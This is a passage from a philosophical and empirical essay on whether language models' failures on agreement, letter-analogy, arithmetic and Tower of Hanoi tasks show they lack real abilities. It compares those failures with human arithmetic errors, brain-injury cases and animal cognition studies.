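Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, objected that the people and the models had not taken the same test. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. Lampinen therefore gave two versions of a model called Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion adjustable numbers, a few example sentences before each test. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex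 sentences, while the larger one beat people on almost every structure. With eight examples, both models improved significantly. Lampinen pointed out that two examples contain less information than the instructions given to people.

This undermines the claim that people can handle such sentences and language models can't. It does not show that GPT-2 had the ability all along, because Lampinen used different and much larger models. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence, since the model stayed the same. The examples probably didn't teach the models the rule, because a couple of sentences is very little from which to learn English agreement, and people had practice too. A model that only stored whole sentences would not have improved after seeing two other sentences.

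### A shuffled alphabet

The other dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems tested. Some of the problems used strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? The natural answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

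Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried problems of this type with a shuffled alphabet and found that models did worse. Damian Hodel and Jevin West got a similar result. Both pairs made the altered-task argument described above, that the models' earlier success depended on how closely the problems resembled the training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They used Hodel and West's alphabet, which begins x y l k w b and later runs r q a h v g. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then r q a h should change to r q a v. In harder problems the last letter moves two places, so x y l k changes to x y l b. Webb and colleagues argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in the list and that language models were known to be bad at counting, so perhaps the models could handle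 the analogy but not the counting.

To test this, they gave GPT-4 the problems with and without the ability to write and run code. It scored about as well as the 196 human participants when it could use code, but significantly worse without any tools. GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to, and used it only to find the positions of letters. Its mistakes were often reasonable, with 46 per cent following a different but valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of the errors people made in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

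However, the two versions of the experiment differed in more than the use of code. In the version without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while in the version with code it usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The improvement could therefore have come from the code, the written reasoning or both, and a third version with written reasoning but no code would have helped to separate them. The version with code also used only 120 problems, against 600 without, so the lack of a significant difference between GPT-4 and people does not establish that they performed equally well. A lack of written reasoning would itself be an auxiliary factor, so the result still counts against premise 2, but it does not show that counting in particular was the cause.

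Counting may also not be auxiliary here. Someone could argue that understanding "the next letter" in general just *is* being able to find it in any ordered list, including an unfamiliar one. Millière and Rathkopf reply that people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but that this is easier for them because they can glance back at it. They think that whether a demand is trivial depends on the system. One has to ask whether the failure comes from the parts that produce the system's successes or from other parts, and scores alone are not always enough to tell.

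### Can an auxiliary factor excuse any failure?

An ingenious defender can always blame a model's failure on something other than a missing ability. They can say that the prompt was confusing, that the text was split into awkward tokens, or that the model ran out of room to write, as some people said in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A psychic who fails in the laboratory can likewise blame the sceptical atmosphere. If every failure has an excuse, no test could show that a model lacks an ability, and claiming that it has one would be empty.

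Each excuse for a failure should be treated as a hypothesis and tested. Its defender should name the factor responsible in advance, and an experimenter should then change only that factor. If the excuse is right, the failure should go away. Any help given to the model must also leave it to exercise the ability being tested. Code that finds a letter's position is acceptable in an analogy test because the model still has to solve the analogy, whereas code that adds two numbers would do the whole task in an addition test.

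The cases above meet this standard to different degrees. Geiping's meets it best, because only the number of rounds changed. Hu and Frank kept the model and the sentences the same and changed how they got the model's answer. Lampinen changed the model as well as the instructions, and Webb and colleagues allowed written reasoning along with the code.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* is a good example of naming a factor in advance. The researchers first found that only a few of the Italian network's 1,300 units carried information about whether a distant subject was singular or plural. Switching off fewer than four of them reduced the network's performance to chance on one kind of sentence. The researchers reasoned that in a nested sentence the outer subject would occupy these units, leaving nothing robust to carry the inner one. They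 therefore predicted errors on the inner verb, but only if other words separated it from its subject while the outer agreement was still pending. Later tests confirmed that the network had this difficulty. It had a mechanism for matching verbs to distant subjects, but not enough capacity to handle two such matches at once.

This standard also limits how long a defender can excuse a model's failures. If an experimenter removes the supposed obstacle and the model still fails, the defender can no longer blame that obstacle. Once experimenters have ruled out several obstacles this way, the best explanation may well be that the model lacks the ability.

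### Right on most attempts

A simpler problem for Premise 2 is that the same model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google set out to measure how often this happens on easy questions. Google DeepMind released their test of 544 prompts in November 2026. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the prompts combine text with an image and the other 228 are text only. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

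The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues wrote new original questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure on it had to look absurd. The exam therefore over-represents easy questions that models get wrong, so its error rates should be higher than a user would meet on ordinary easy questions.

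Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The five best got 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts right on a single attempt, and all five solved every family at least once in four attempts. But when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts, these five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

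The stricter measure requires sixteen correct answers in a row, which would be hard for anyone. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on one attempt, even though a question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four raters had got it right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on one attempt. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in about 70 per cent of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but it did so in 92.4 per cent. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families.

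Solving a family at least once in four attempts is weak evidence of an ability by itself, since someone guessing among five possible answers would do so 59 per cent of the time. But nobody gets 96 per cent on a single attempt by guessing in this way. These models have some method of getting the answers, and it sometimes fails. A wrong answer on one attempt therefore can't show that they lack such a method, so premise 2 is false as it stands.

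The results don't refute the weaker premise that a computing system would *rarely* fail at something easy. The five best models rarely fail, even on questions chosen to make models fail. But the results don't show how these models succeed. Inconsistency alone wouldn't rule out a table either, because a table could store several answers to a question and pick one at random, as Block's machine does.

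### How much one failed sum should shift belief

If failure is possible under either explanation, how strongly it supports one over the other depends on how much more likely it is under that one. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the updated odds.

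Suppose a model has to add two 40-digit numbers without written reasoning, and gets the answer wrong. Compare two explanations:

- *Stored sums.* The model can answer only if it has stored this exact sum. There are nearly 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers, so it almost certainly hasn't, and the probability of failure is practically 1.
- *Procedure with slips.* The model adds column by column and has a 2 per cent chance of a slip in each column. It gets all 40 columns right with probability 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, so the probability of failure is about 0.55.

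The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. Someone who began with even odds should now put them at 1.8 to 1 in favour of stored sums, which is a probability of 64 per cent. That is a real shift, but a small one, because both explanations made failure likely. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of slips:

| Chance of a slip per column | Chance that the procedure fails | Likelihood ratio | Belief in stored sums, starting from 50% |
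|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 25 | 96% |
| 1% | 33% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2% | 55% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 5% | 87% | 1.1 | 53% |

Premise 2 in effect assumes that a procedure never slips, so one failure settles the matter. A pocket calculator comes close to this. Whether a language model would is an empirical question, and a model's scores on shorter sums can help to answer it. A procedure with a 2 per cent slip rate would get about 82 per cent of ten-digit sums right, while one with a 0.1 per cent rate would get 99 per cent right. If a model scores 82 per cent on ten-digit sums, it would be a mistake to use the table's top row to interpret its failure at forty digits.

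These figures compare only two explanations. A model that relied on rules of thumb would probably fail at forty digits too, so the failure does little to show whether a model uses rules of thumb or stored sums.

Repeated failures can be stronger evidence than a single one. If the slips are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten failures out of ten would favour stored sums by about 365 to 1 over a procedure with a 2 per cent slip rate, but by only about 4 to 1 over one with a 5 per cent rate. Repetition may not help at all if an auxiliary factor affects every attempt. A model that could carry across only twenty columns in one forward pass would fail at nearly every 40-digit sum, just as a table would, so a thousand failures would be hardly better evidence than one.

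A failure would be more informative if the obstacle were removed. Suppose that letting the model write out its columns would cut a procedure's slip rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent per column, while a table of stored sums would still almost certainly fail. If the model then got the sum wrong, the same person's belief in stored sums should rise from 50 per cent to 96 per cent. Without the written columns, it would have risen only to 53 per cent.

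## People who cannot add

A common reply to the argument from a failed sum is that people fail at sums too. Spelled out, the reply has two premises:

1. Some people cannot add.
2. Those people are not lookup tables.

Therefore, being unable to add does not make a system a lookup table.

Some people can't add, and they aren't lookup tables, so failing at addition doesn't show that a model is only a lookup table. But the existence of these people doesn't show that any particular model computes, either. We have plenty of other evidence that people compute, and the dispute is about whether there is similar evidence for a model.

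The reply refutes premises 2 and 4 as universal claims, but each needs a different counterexample. Under premise 2, a system that computed its answers would not fail, so the counterexample has to be someone who works out sums and still gets some wrong. Premise 4 extends a conclusion about one task to the whole system, so a counterexample is someone who can't do sums but can work out other things. The phrase "people who cannot add" covers both groups, as well as people who can add in some ways but not others.

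### Approximate sums without number words

Munduruku, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for exact numbers above five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested its speakers in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*. In one task, people watched two groups of dots drop into a can and judged whether there were more dots in it than in a third group. Munduruku speakers did about as well as French speakers, although the groups were far too large for them to name. In another task, some dots went into a can, some came out, and people reported how many were left. The answer was always small enough to name, but Munduruku speakers made many errors when the can started with more than four or five dots, while French speakers made few.

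These people can't add large numbers exactly, but they can estimate totals they haven't seen before, so it would be wrong to say that they can't add. Their estimates are much like those of someone who uses a rule of thumb to place 58 + 26 somewhere in the eighties. Premise 4 therefore fails even within arithmetic, since their failure at exact sums did not extend to approximate ones.

The parallel with language models is loose, however. Munduruku speakers probably failed because they had no means of counting that far. A language model's training data contains more number words and worked sums than anyone could read in a lifetime, so lack of exposure is a poor explanation for its failures.

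### Lost facts and lost methods

Dyscalculia is a lasting difficulty in learning arithmetic that low intelligence or poor schooling does not explain. Most estimates are that 3 to 7 per cent of people have it. Landerl, Bevan and Butterworth (2004) found that eight- and nine-year-olds with dyscalculia did well on tests of vocabulary and working memory but poorly on basic number tasks, such as counting dots. In *The Mathematical Brain* (1999), Brian Butterworth described a man called Charles who had a degree in psychology but did simple sums on his fingers. Charles's difficulty with arithmetic did not mean that he could not reason.

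After a brain injury, people can lose stored answers to arithmetic problems but keep some understanding of what to do with numbers. In 1982 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor, DRC, who had had a haemorrhage in the left side of his brain. He could still explain what the operations meant and estimate answers sensibly, but he could no longer reliably recall the answers to simple sums. Asked for 5 + 7, he once answered "13 roughly". Margarete Hittmair-Delazer and colleagues (1994) described a man who had lost many multiplication facts and worked them out from facts he still knew, for example by doubling.

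Other patients show the reverse pattern. Girelli and Delazer (1996) described one who knew simple subtraction facts but, in longer problems, subtracted the smaller digit from the larger even when the smaller was on top. Given 42 − 17, someone with this habit works out 7 − 2 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3, and answers 35 instead of 25. Delazer and Benke (1997) described a patient, JG, who could still produce answers from the multiplication tables but had lost the understanding needed to derive one result from another.

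For multiplication, JG was about as close to a lookup table as a person can get. This counts against the assumption that no person's answers come from a table. It counts even more against premise 4, because JG was not *only* a lookup table. JG's multiplication answers were often right, while DRC, who had kept the understanding that JG had lost, got simple sums wrong.

### Slips, and sums too long for the head

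Most people who get a sum wrong can add. When Campbell and Graham (1985) timed adults on one-digit multiplication, the adults got 7 or 8 per cent of the problems wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a mistake in simple arithmetic in power stations at about 3 in 100, even when people check their own work without redoing it on a fresh sheet. That figure was an estimate for risk calculations, not a measurement of one task. Nobody takes such errors as evidence that engineers look up their answers. People who can add but make mistakes are the clearest counterexamples to premise 2.

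Almost nobody can add two 40-digit numbers after hearing them once. The numbers contain 80 digits, and most adults can repeat back only about seven. Graham Hitch (1978) gave people much shorter sums to do in their heads and found that they were more likely to forget a digit or partial result when there were more steps before they used it. When people who fail at the 40-digit sum do it on paper, they need to keep only two digits and a carry in mind at a time.

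The digits stay in a language model's text, so it does not have to remember them as a listener does. A model that must answer at once is more like a person who can see both numbers but has to give the total from left to right, without writing anything down. That is hard in a different way, because a carry that starts far to the right can occasionally change the leading digit.

### How much skilled adults retrieve

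People who add well also rely on stored answers. Nearly all of them recall single-digit sums from memory, like the occupant of the Summation Room who has memorised the ten-by-ten table, so recalling these sums doesn't mean that someone can't add.

Psychologists disagree about how often adults retrieve the answers to simple sums from memory. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that young children's answer times rose by about 400 milliseconds for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if the children were counting up from the larger one. Adults' times rose by only about 20 milliseconds per unit, which seemed much too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults retrieve the answer about 95 per cent of the time and count the rest of the time, which would produce an average rise of 20 milliseconds per unit. When LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) asked adults how they had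 solved each sum, they reported retrieving only about 70 per cent of the answers. For the rest, they said they had counted or split up the numbers, for instance by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5.

Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) revived the idea that adults add small numbers by counting. They found that answer times rose steadily with the size of the numbers, even in sums as small as 2 + 3, and proposed that adults run through a counting procedure too quickly to notice it. Chen and Campbell (2018) reviewed the evidence and found it unconvincing, arguing that differences in how strongly people remember each sum could explain the times.

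Decades of experiments on cooperative participants have not settled whether an ordinary adult computes 3 + 2 or looks it up in memory, so a wrong answer from a chatbot is unlikely to settle the same question about a language model.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known comparison between people's failures and those of models uses a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, instead of a sum. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The recipe for n disks is simple. The player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each added disk therefore roughly doubles the work, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

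In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder step by step without changing the rules, and a simulator could check every move. They collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without the long reasoning.

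On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles the reasoning helped, and on hard ones both kinds of model solved almost none. For the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The models did no better even when the prompt contained the solution method and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

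#### Output length and unsolvable puzzles

Objections came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the models had run up against limits on the length of their answers. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But length limits can explain failure only on the largest puzzles. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for twelve disks, and the collapse came well before that. An earlier version of the reply had assumed that models list every intermediate state, which put the limit near seven disks. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen suggested instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

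In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks and pointed out that most attempts went wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that stops to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list, so saving space does not explain these errors.

The objection to River Crossing was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. The researchers dropped those cases, but replied that the models mostly failed at three pairs, where a solution takes only eleven moves. The impossible cases are still a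 good reason to check premise 1 before arguing about the others.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could give a method that works for sizes they had failed to solve move by move. It is weak evidence that they had worked out the method themselves, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common online. A model might reproduce one correctly without being able to carry out its steps.

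#### Fewer moves at a time

If output length were the main problem, asking for a few moves at a time should fix it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often making legal moves in a loop. But puzzle size alone was a poor guide to what the model could do. It did very well on solvable River Crossing puzzles, reliably getting 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. Its hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

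Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let two models without long reasoning make one move at a time and showed them the board after each move. Accuracy collapsed even earlier than when the models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models kept returning to positions they had already visited and making the same moves again. These were single runs on older models, but they count against the idea that losing track of the board was the only obstacle.

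A different approach was far more successful. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate run of a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

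pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in a hundred million moves. The full solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of any error would be about 1 per cent. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly make an error within the first thousand moves. The actual system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that did no long reasoning. This shows that a model can fail a task as a whole even when it can carry out each step. It does not show that a model could have organised the work by itself, because the researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand.

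#### Does a sudden collapse rule out a procedure?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) stated an assumption behind much of this debate. They expected a system that really follows a procedure to get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and one that matches patterns to collapse abruptly. They tested six models on nine puzzles and found abrupt collapses, but where these occurred varied by model and puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse on the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi, while GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on logic problems. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these thresholds describe early 2026 at best.

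The assumption is doubtful, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. Someone who follows the recipe but has a 1 per cent chance of error on each move would solve 73 per cent of five-disk puzzles but only 8 per cent of eight-disk ones. We should therefore expect a sudden drop even from someone who follows the procedure but occasionally slips.

But independent slips can't explain all of the results. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved a little under 80 per cent of seven-disk puzzles and almost no eight-disk ones. If it had solved 75 per cent at seven disks and its slips were independent, it should have solved about 56 per cent at eight.

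Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for steeper drops. They suggest that small errors in how a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens add up over a long text, until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. This leads to a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, r for the level of noise and q for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula for a task of length c simplifies to:

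accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Accuracy stays close to 100 per cent for short tasks and then falls faster than it would if slips were independent. Starting from 75 per cent at seven disks, the formula predicts about 29 per cent at eight, or about 14 per cent if q is 4. That is closer to Claude's result but still too high.

Using about 200,000 prompts, Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fit the results of three models well on most of eight tasks. They did not test Claude. For one task, the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disk labels to prevent recall and put an explicit method in the prompt. They conclude that accumulating errors explain the collapse better than a failure of reasoning. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked again when they made the model follow one method. They suspect that the model had been switching between methods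 for numbers of different lengths, which would be neither a lookup table nor the single procedure taught in schools.

One of Apple's findings also suggests unsteady methods. Claude typically got through about 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but fewer than 50 of the twelve-disk one. The shortest solutions to these two puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, so a system applying the recipe the same way to both should be equally reliable over those moves, apart from chance.

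#### The reply that people fail too

Many people would also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, especially without a board, and Apple's paper reported no tests of people. Marcus, who welcomed the paper's conclusions, accepted this as a weakness. But he answered that people invented calculators because people are unreliable at long, tedious problems. In his view, a generally intelligent machine should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and it shouldn't fail to carry a digit in addition just because people sometimes do. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for machines with gigabytes of it.

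This is a reasonable standard for a machine that people will depend on. But failing it doesn't show that a machine isn't computing, since every human accountant fails it too. The point about memory is less convincing than it looks, because the gigabytes mostly hold what the model learned in training, not its work on the current problem. The model can keep track of that work in its written reasoning, though, and it still failed on the Tower of Hanoi.

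Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that the argument rested on how the models went about the task, particularly their failure to do better when given the solution, and not on a claim that people have no limits. This is a better argument than one from failure alone, but it has to account for the fact that people also lose their place when following simple instructions hundreds of times.

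### Where the comparison breaks down

People who can't do a long sum in their heads can usually do it on paper. The nearest equivalent for a model is written reasoning, and the comparison holds up well when writing turns failure into success. But the models that failed at eight disks could already write out their reasoning, so they were more like a person who has pen and paper and still goes wrong after 40 moves. Carelessness explains that kind of error more easily in a person than in a machine.

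People also often know when they are failing or likely to fail. DRC said "roughly", and most people asked to add 40-digit numbers in their heads would decline to try. But the models that Su and colleagues tested could see their full history of moves and still went in loops. This is only a difference of degree, since people miss many of their own slips, as the *Reactor Safety Study* assumed. It also has little to do with whether a model is a lookup table, since a pocket calculator computes its answers and can't detect its own errors either.

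The most important difference is which abilities go together. Children learn to add years before they learn to prove theorems, and the later skills build on the earlier ones. If a stranger can't add 47 and 35, they probably can't do calculus either. The exceptions mostly follow brain injury. Hittmair-Delazer, Sailer and Benke (1995) described a patient who failed at simple sums but could still work with algebraic expressions. Among healthy mathematicians, examples of poor arithmetic are mostly slips and anecdotes, like the story that Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest of the twentieth century, offered 57 as an example of a prime number (it is 3 × 19).

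This probably explains much of premise 4's appeal. The premise is a good rule of thumb about people, but it misleads when applied to systems that did not learn arithmetic first. However, anyone who defends a model this way gives up part of the original comparison with people who cannot add. If the abilities that go together in models are so different from those that go together in people, the fact that a person who fails at sums can still reason is no evidence that a model that fails at sums can reason too.

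### Judging models against an ideal person

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for a bias he saw in research on animal minds. People with this bias take human abilities as the standard and exaggerate what those abilities are. A researcher might deny that an ape understands something because the ape relies on simple cues, without asking whether people rely on the same cues. Buckner later applied the idea to artificial neural networks, whose critics can make the same mistake.

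The claim that "a system that really could add would never get this wrong" is mistaken if it is based on people, because people get 3 or 8 per cent of quite simple problems wrong. A fair comparison would give people the same test under the same conditions. The results could also weaken the case for a model. If most adults could easily solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi with pen and paper, "people fail too" would be a poor defence of a model that failed it.

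The charge doesn't fit every critic. Marcus openly prefers the calculator's standard to the human one, and Mirzadeh explicitly denied assuming that people have no limits. The opposite mistake is to excuse any failure by finding some person who shares it. Millière and Rathkopf, who cite Buckner's work, warn that fighting one bias with another doesn't make anyone impartial. They think researchers are right to start from human abilities when deciding what to look for in a model, but shouldn't require the model to do things the way humans do.

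### Plus and quus

If adders can make mistakes, it is natural to ask what makes someone who gives wrong answers an adder at all, rather than someone who is doing something else correctly. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem of this sort in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation called "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

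Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have said 5 to be consistent. All your past answers fit both operations, so they can't show which one you were following.

Kripke argued that your disposition to answer 125, even before anyone asked, doesn't settle which operation you meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions settled it, a man who regularly forgot to carry would never be wrong, because he would be correctly performing an operation in which nobody carries. Counting only his dispositions "under ideal conditions" doesn't obviously help. If those are simply the conditions in which he gives the right sums, the reply is circular.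 The definition of competence in terms of ideal conditions risks the same circularity.

Kripke also pointed out that machines can break, and that whether a given output is a malfunction depends on what the machine's designer intended. We can consult the design of a pocket calculator, but nobody designed a language model's way of adding, so we have no design to check when deciding which of its answers are malfunctions.

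Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that a community counts people as adding when their answers agree with everyone else's often enough. A child who sometimes answers 124 to 68 + 57 still counts as adding, unlike one who answers 5 to every large sum. This describes how we judge people, but a big enough table of correct sums would also meet the standard.

A more useful test is to ask what would correct the mistakes. Correcting a table's wrong entry for 68 + 57 fixes only that answer. The patient who always took the smaller digit from the larger had one faulty step, and correcting it would fix a huge number of subtractions, including ones nobody had ever set him, so he was computing his wrong answers. This test distinguishes a flawed procedure from a flawed table, though it doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, who can reinterpret the steps as easily as the sums.

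Teachers ask pupils to show their working to see how they reached their answers. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* notes that a nine-year-old who can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly passes the exam. OpenAI's o1-mini could do the same, but it scored only 69.2 per cent on six-digit by eight-digit problems, which makes it hard to say that it knows how to multiply. Nobody sets the child those problems, because the child's correct working has already convinced the teacher. According to the post, a model's written reasoning probably can't provide the same evidence, since it is only more output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. People's accounts of their own arithmetic aren't entirely reliable either. If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right, adults who say they just remembered that 3 + 2 is 5 actually counted.

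## Senses that animals, people and models lack

Another reply to the argument is to compare models with creatures that lack a sense. Bees see ultraviolet light, which reveals markings on flowers that look plain to people, and European robins use the Earth's magnetic field to find their way on migration. People can do neither, but nobody concludes that they can't reason, because they don't receive the sensory information they would need to reason about.

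The comparison counts against premises 2 and 4. A system that receives a garbled question will usually get the answer wrong however well it computes, which contradicts premise 2. Premise 4 extends a conclusion about one task to everything a system does, but Leonhard Euler kept producing new mathematical results at a remarkable rate after going almost completely blind. Like the comparison with people who cannot add, this one only removes an objection, and a model's poor vision would not show that it reasons.

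In the early twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each species lives in its own world, the one its senses present, which he called its *Umwelt*. His best-known example was the tick, which he described as having no eyes. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then drops. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a bare patch of skin and bites. A test that relied on colours would show only that the tick can't see them. According to a 2016 review in Prospect, the primatologist Frans de Waal argues that people who don't try to enter an animal's Umwelt end up concluding that it can't do things it can do perfectly well.

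### Hands, trunks and noses

In an interview with Mirsky (2016), in *Different Minds*, de Waal recalls that researchers thought gibbons stupid because they did nothing in a task that required pulling a string to get food. Gibbons' long hands are good for swinging from branches but bad for picking up a string from a flat surface. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck repeated the task with the ends of the strings raised.

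*Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)* (Cunningham, 2006) describes an experiment in which four gibbons reached through wire mesh for strings on a table. In the easiest problem, the string had a piece of banana at the far end, and the gibbons took about nine seconds on average to get it. In the hardest, the string ran round a peg, and the gibbon had to pull the end fastened to the mesh, which at first moved the food further away. All four solved this too, in 94 seconds on average. Beck thought they had done at least as well as chimpanzees in similar experiments.

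Gibbons can solve string problems, but it is less certain that they succeeded because the strings were raised. Beck's experiment, as Cunningham describes it, did not test the same gibbons on flat strings, so the comparison is with other animals in other studies. The gibbons' success also does not prove insight, because in 11 of the 12 hardest trials that they solved, they had first pulled the wrong end.

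Awkward hands don't explain every failure either. In Cunningham's own experiments, gibbons could rake in food when the rake was already in line with it. When they had to position the rake themselves, none showed any foresight about what to do, although they had handled rakes well enough before. Cunningham thought low motivation might have contributed.

Elephants tend to refuse to pick up a stick to reach food. De Waal's explanation is that the trunk is also the nose, so holding a stick gets in the way of smelling the food. But they will move a box under food that hangs too high to reach.

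Elephants also did badly at first on the mirror test of self-recognition. Daniel Povinelli tested two Asian elephants in 1989, and neither passed. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, pointed out that his mirror was fairly small and well out of the elephants' reach. At the Bronx Zoo, they put up a mirror almost two and a half metres square that three elephants could touch and look behind. They then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other, as a control in case the elephants noticed the feel or smell of the paint.

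One elephant, Happy, passed. She touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the white cross and never near the invisible one. But she ignored the marks on later days, and the other two elephants never touched theirs. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that elephants may not care about a small paint mark because they regularly cover themselves in dust and mud. This second explanation for failure is plausible, but it needs its own test.

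Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, used a test without a mirror. An elephant had to stand on a mat, pick up a stick that was tied to the mat, and pass the stick to a person, which it could do only after stepping off the mat. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where they didn't need to. They evidently took their own bodies into account, though this may not be the same ability as recognising oneself in a mirror.

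Dogs show little sign of using mirrors to examine themselves, but they rely on smell more than sight. *Smelling themselves* (Horowitz, 2017) therefore tested 36 pet dogs with tins to sniff. One tin held the dog's own urine, and another held the same urine with a second smell added, as a counterpart to the paint mark in the mirror test. The dogs sniffed the altered urine for longer. However, the added smell came from diseased tissue, and the dogs sniffed that tissue almost as long by itself, so perhaps they were just interested in the new smell. In a second experiment, with 12 dogs and aniseed oil, the dogs spent longer on the altered urine than on either the plain urine or the aniseed alone.

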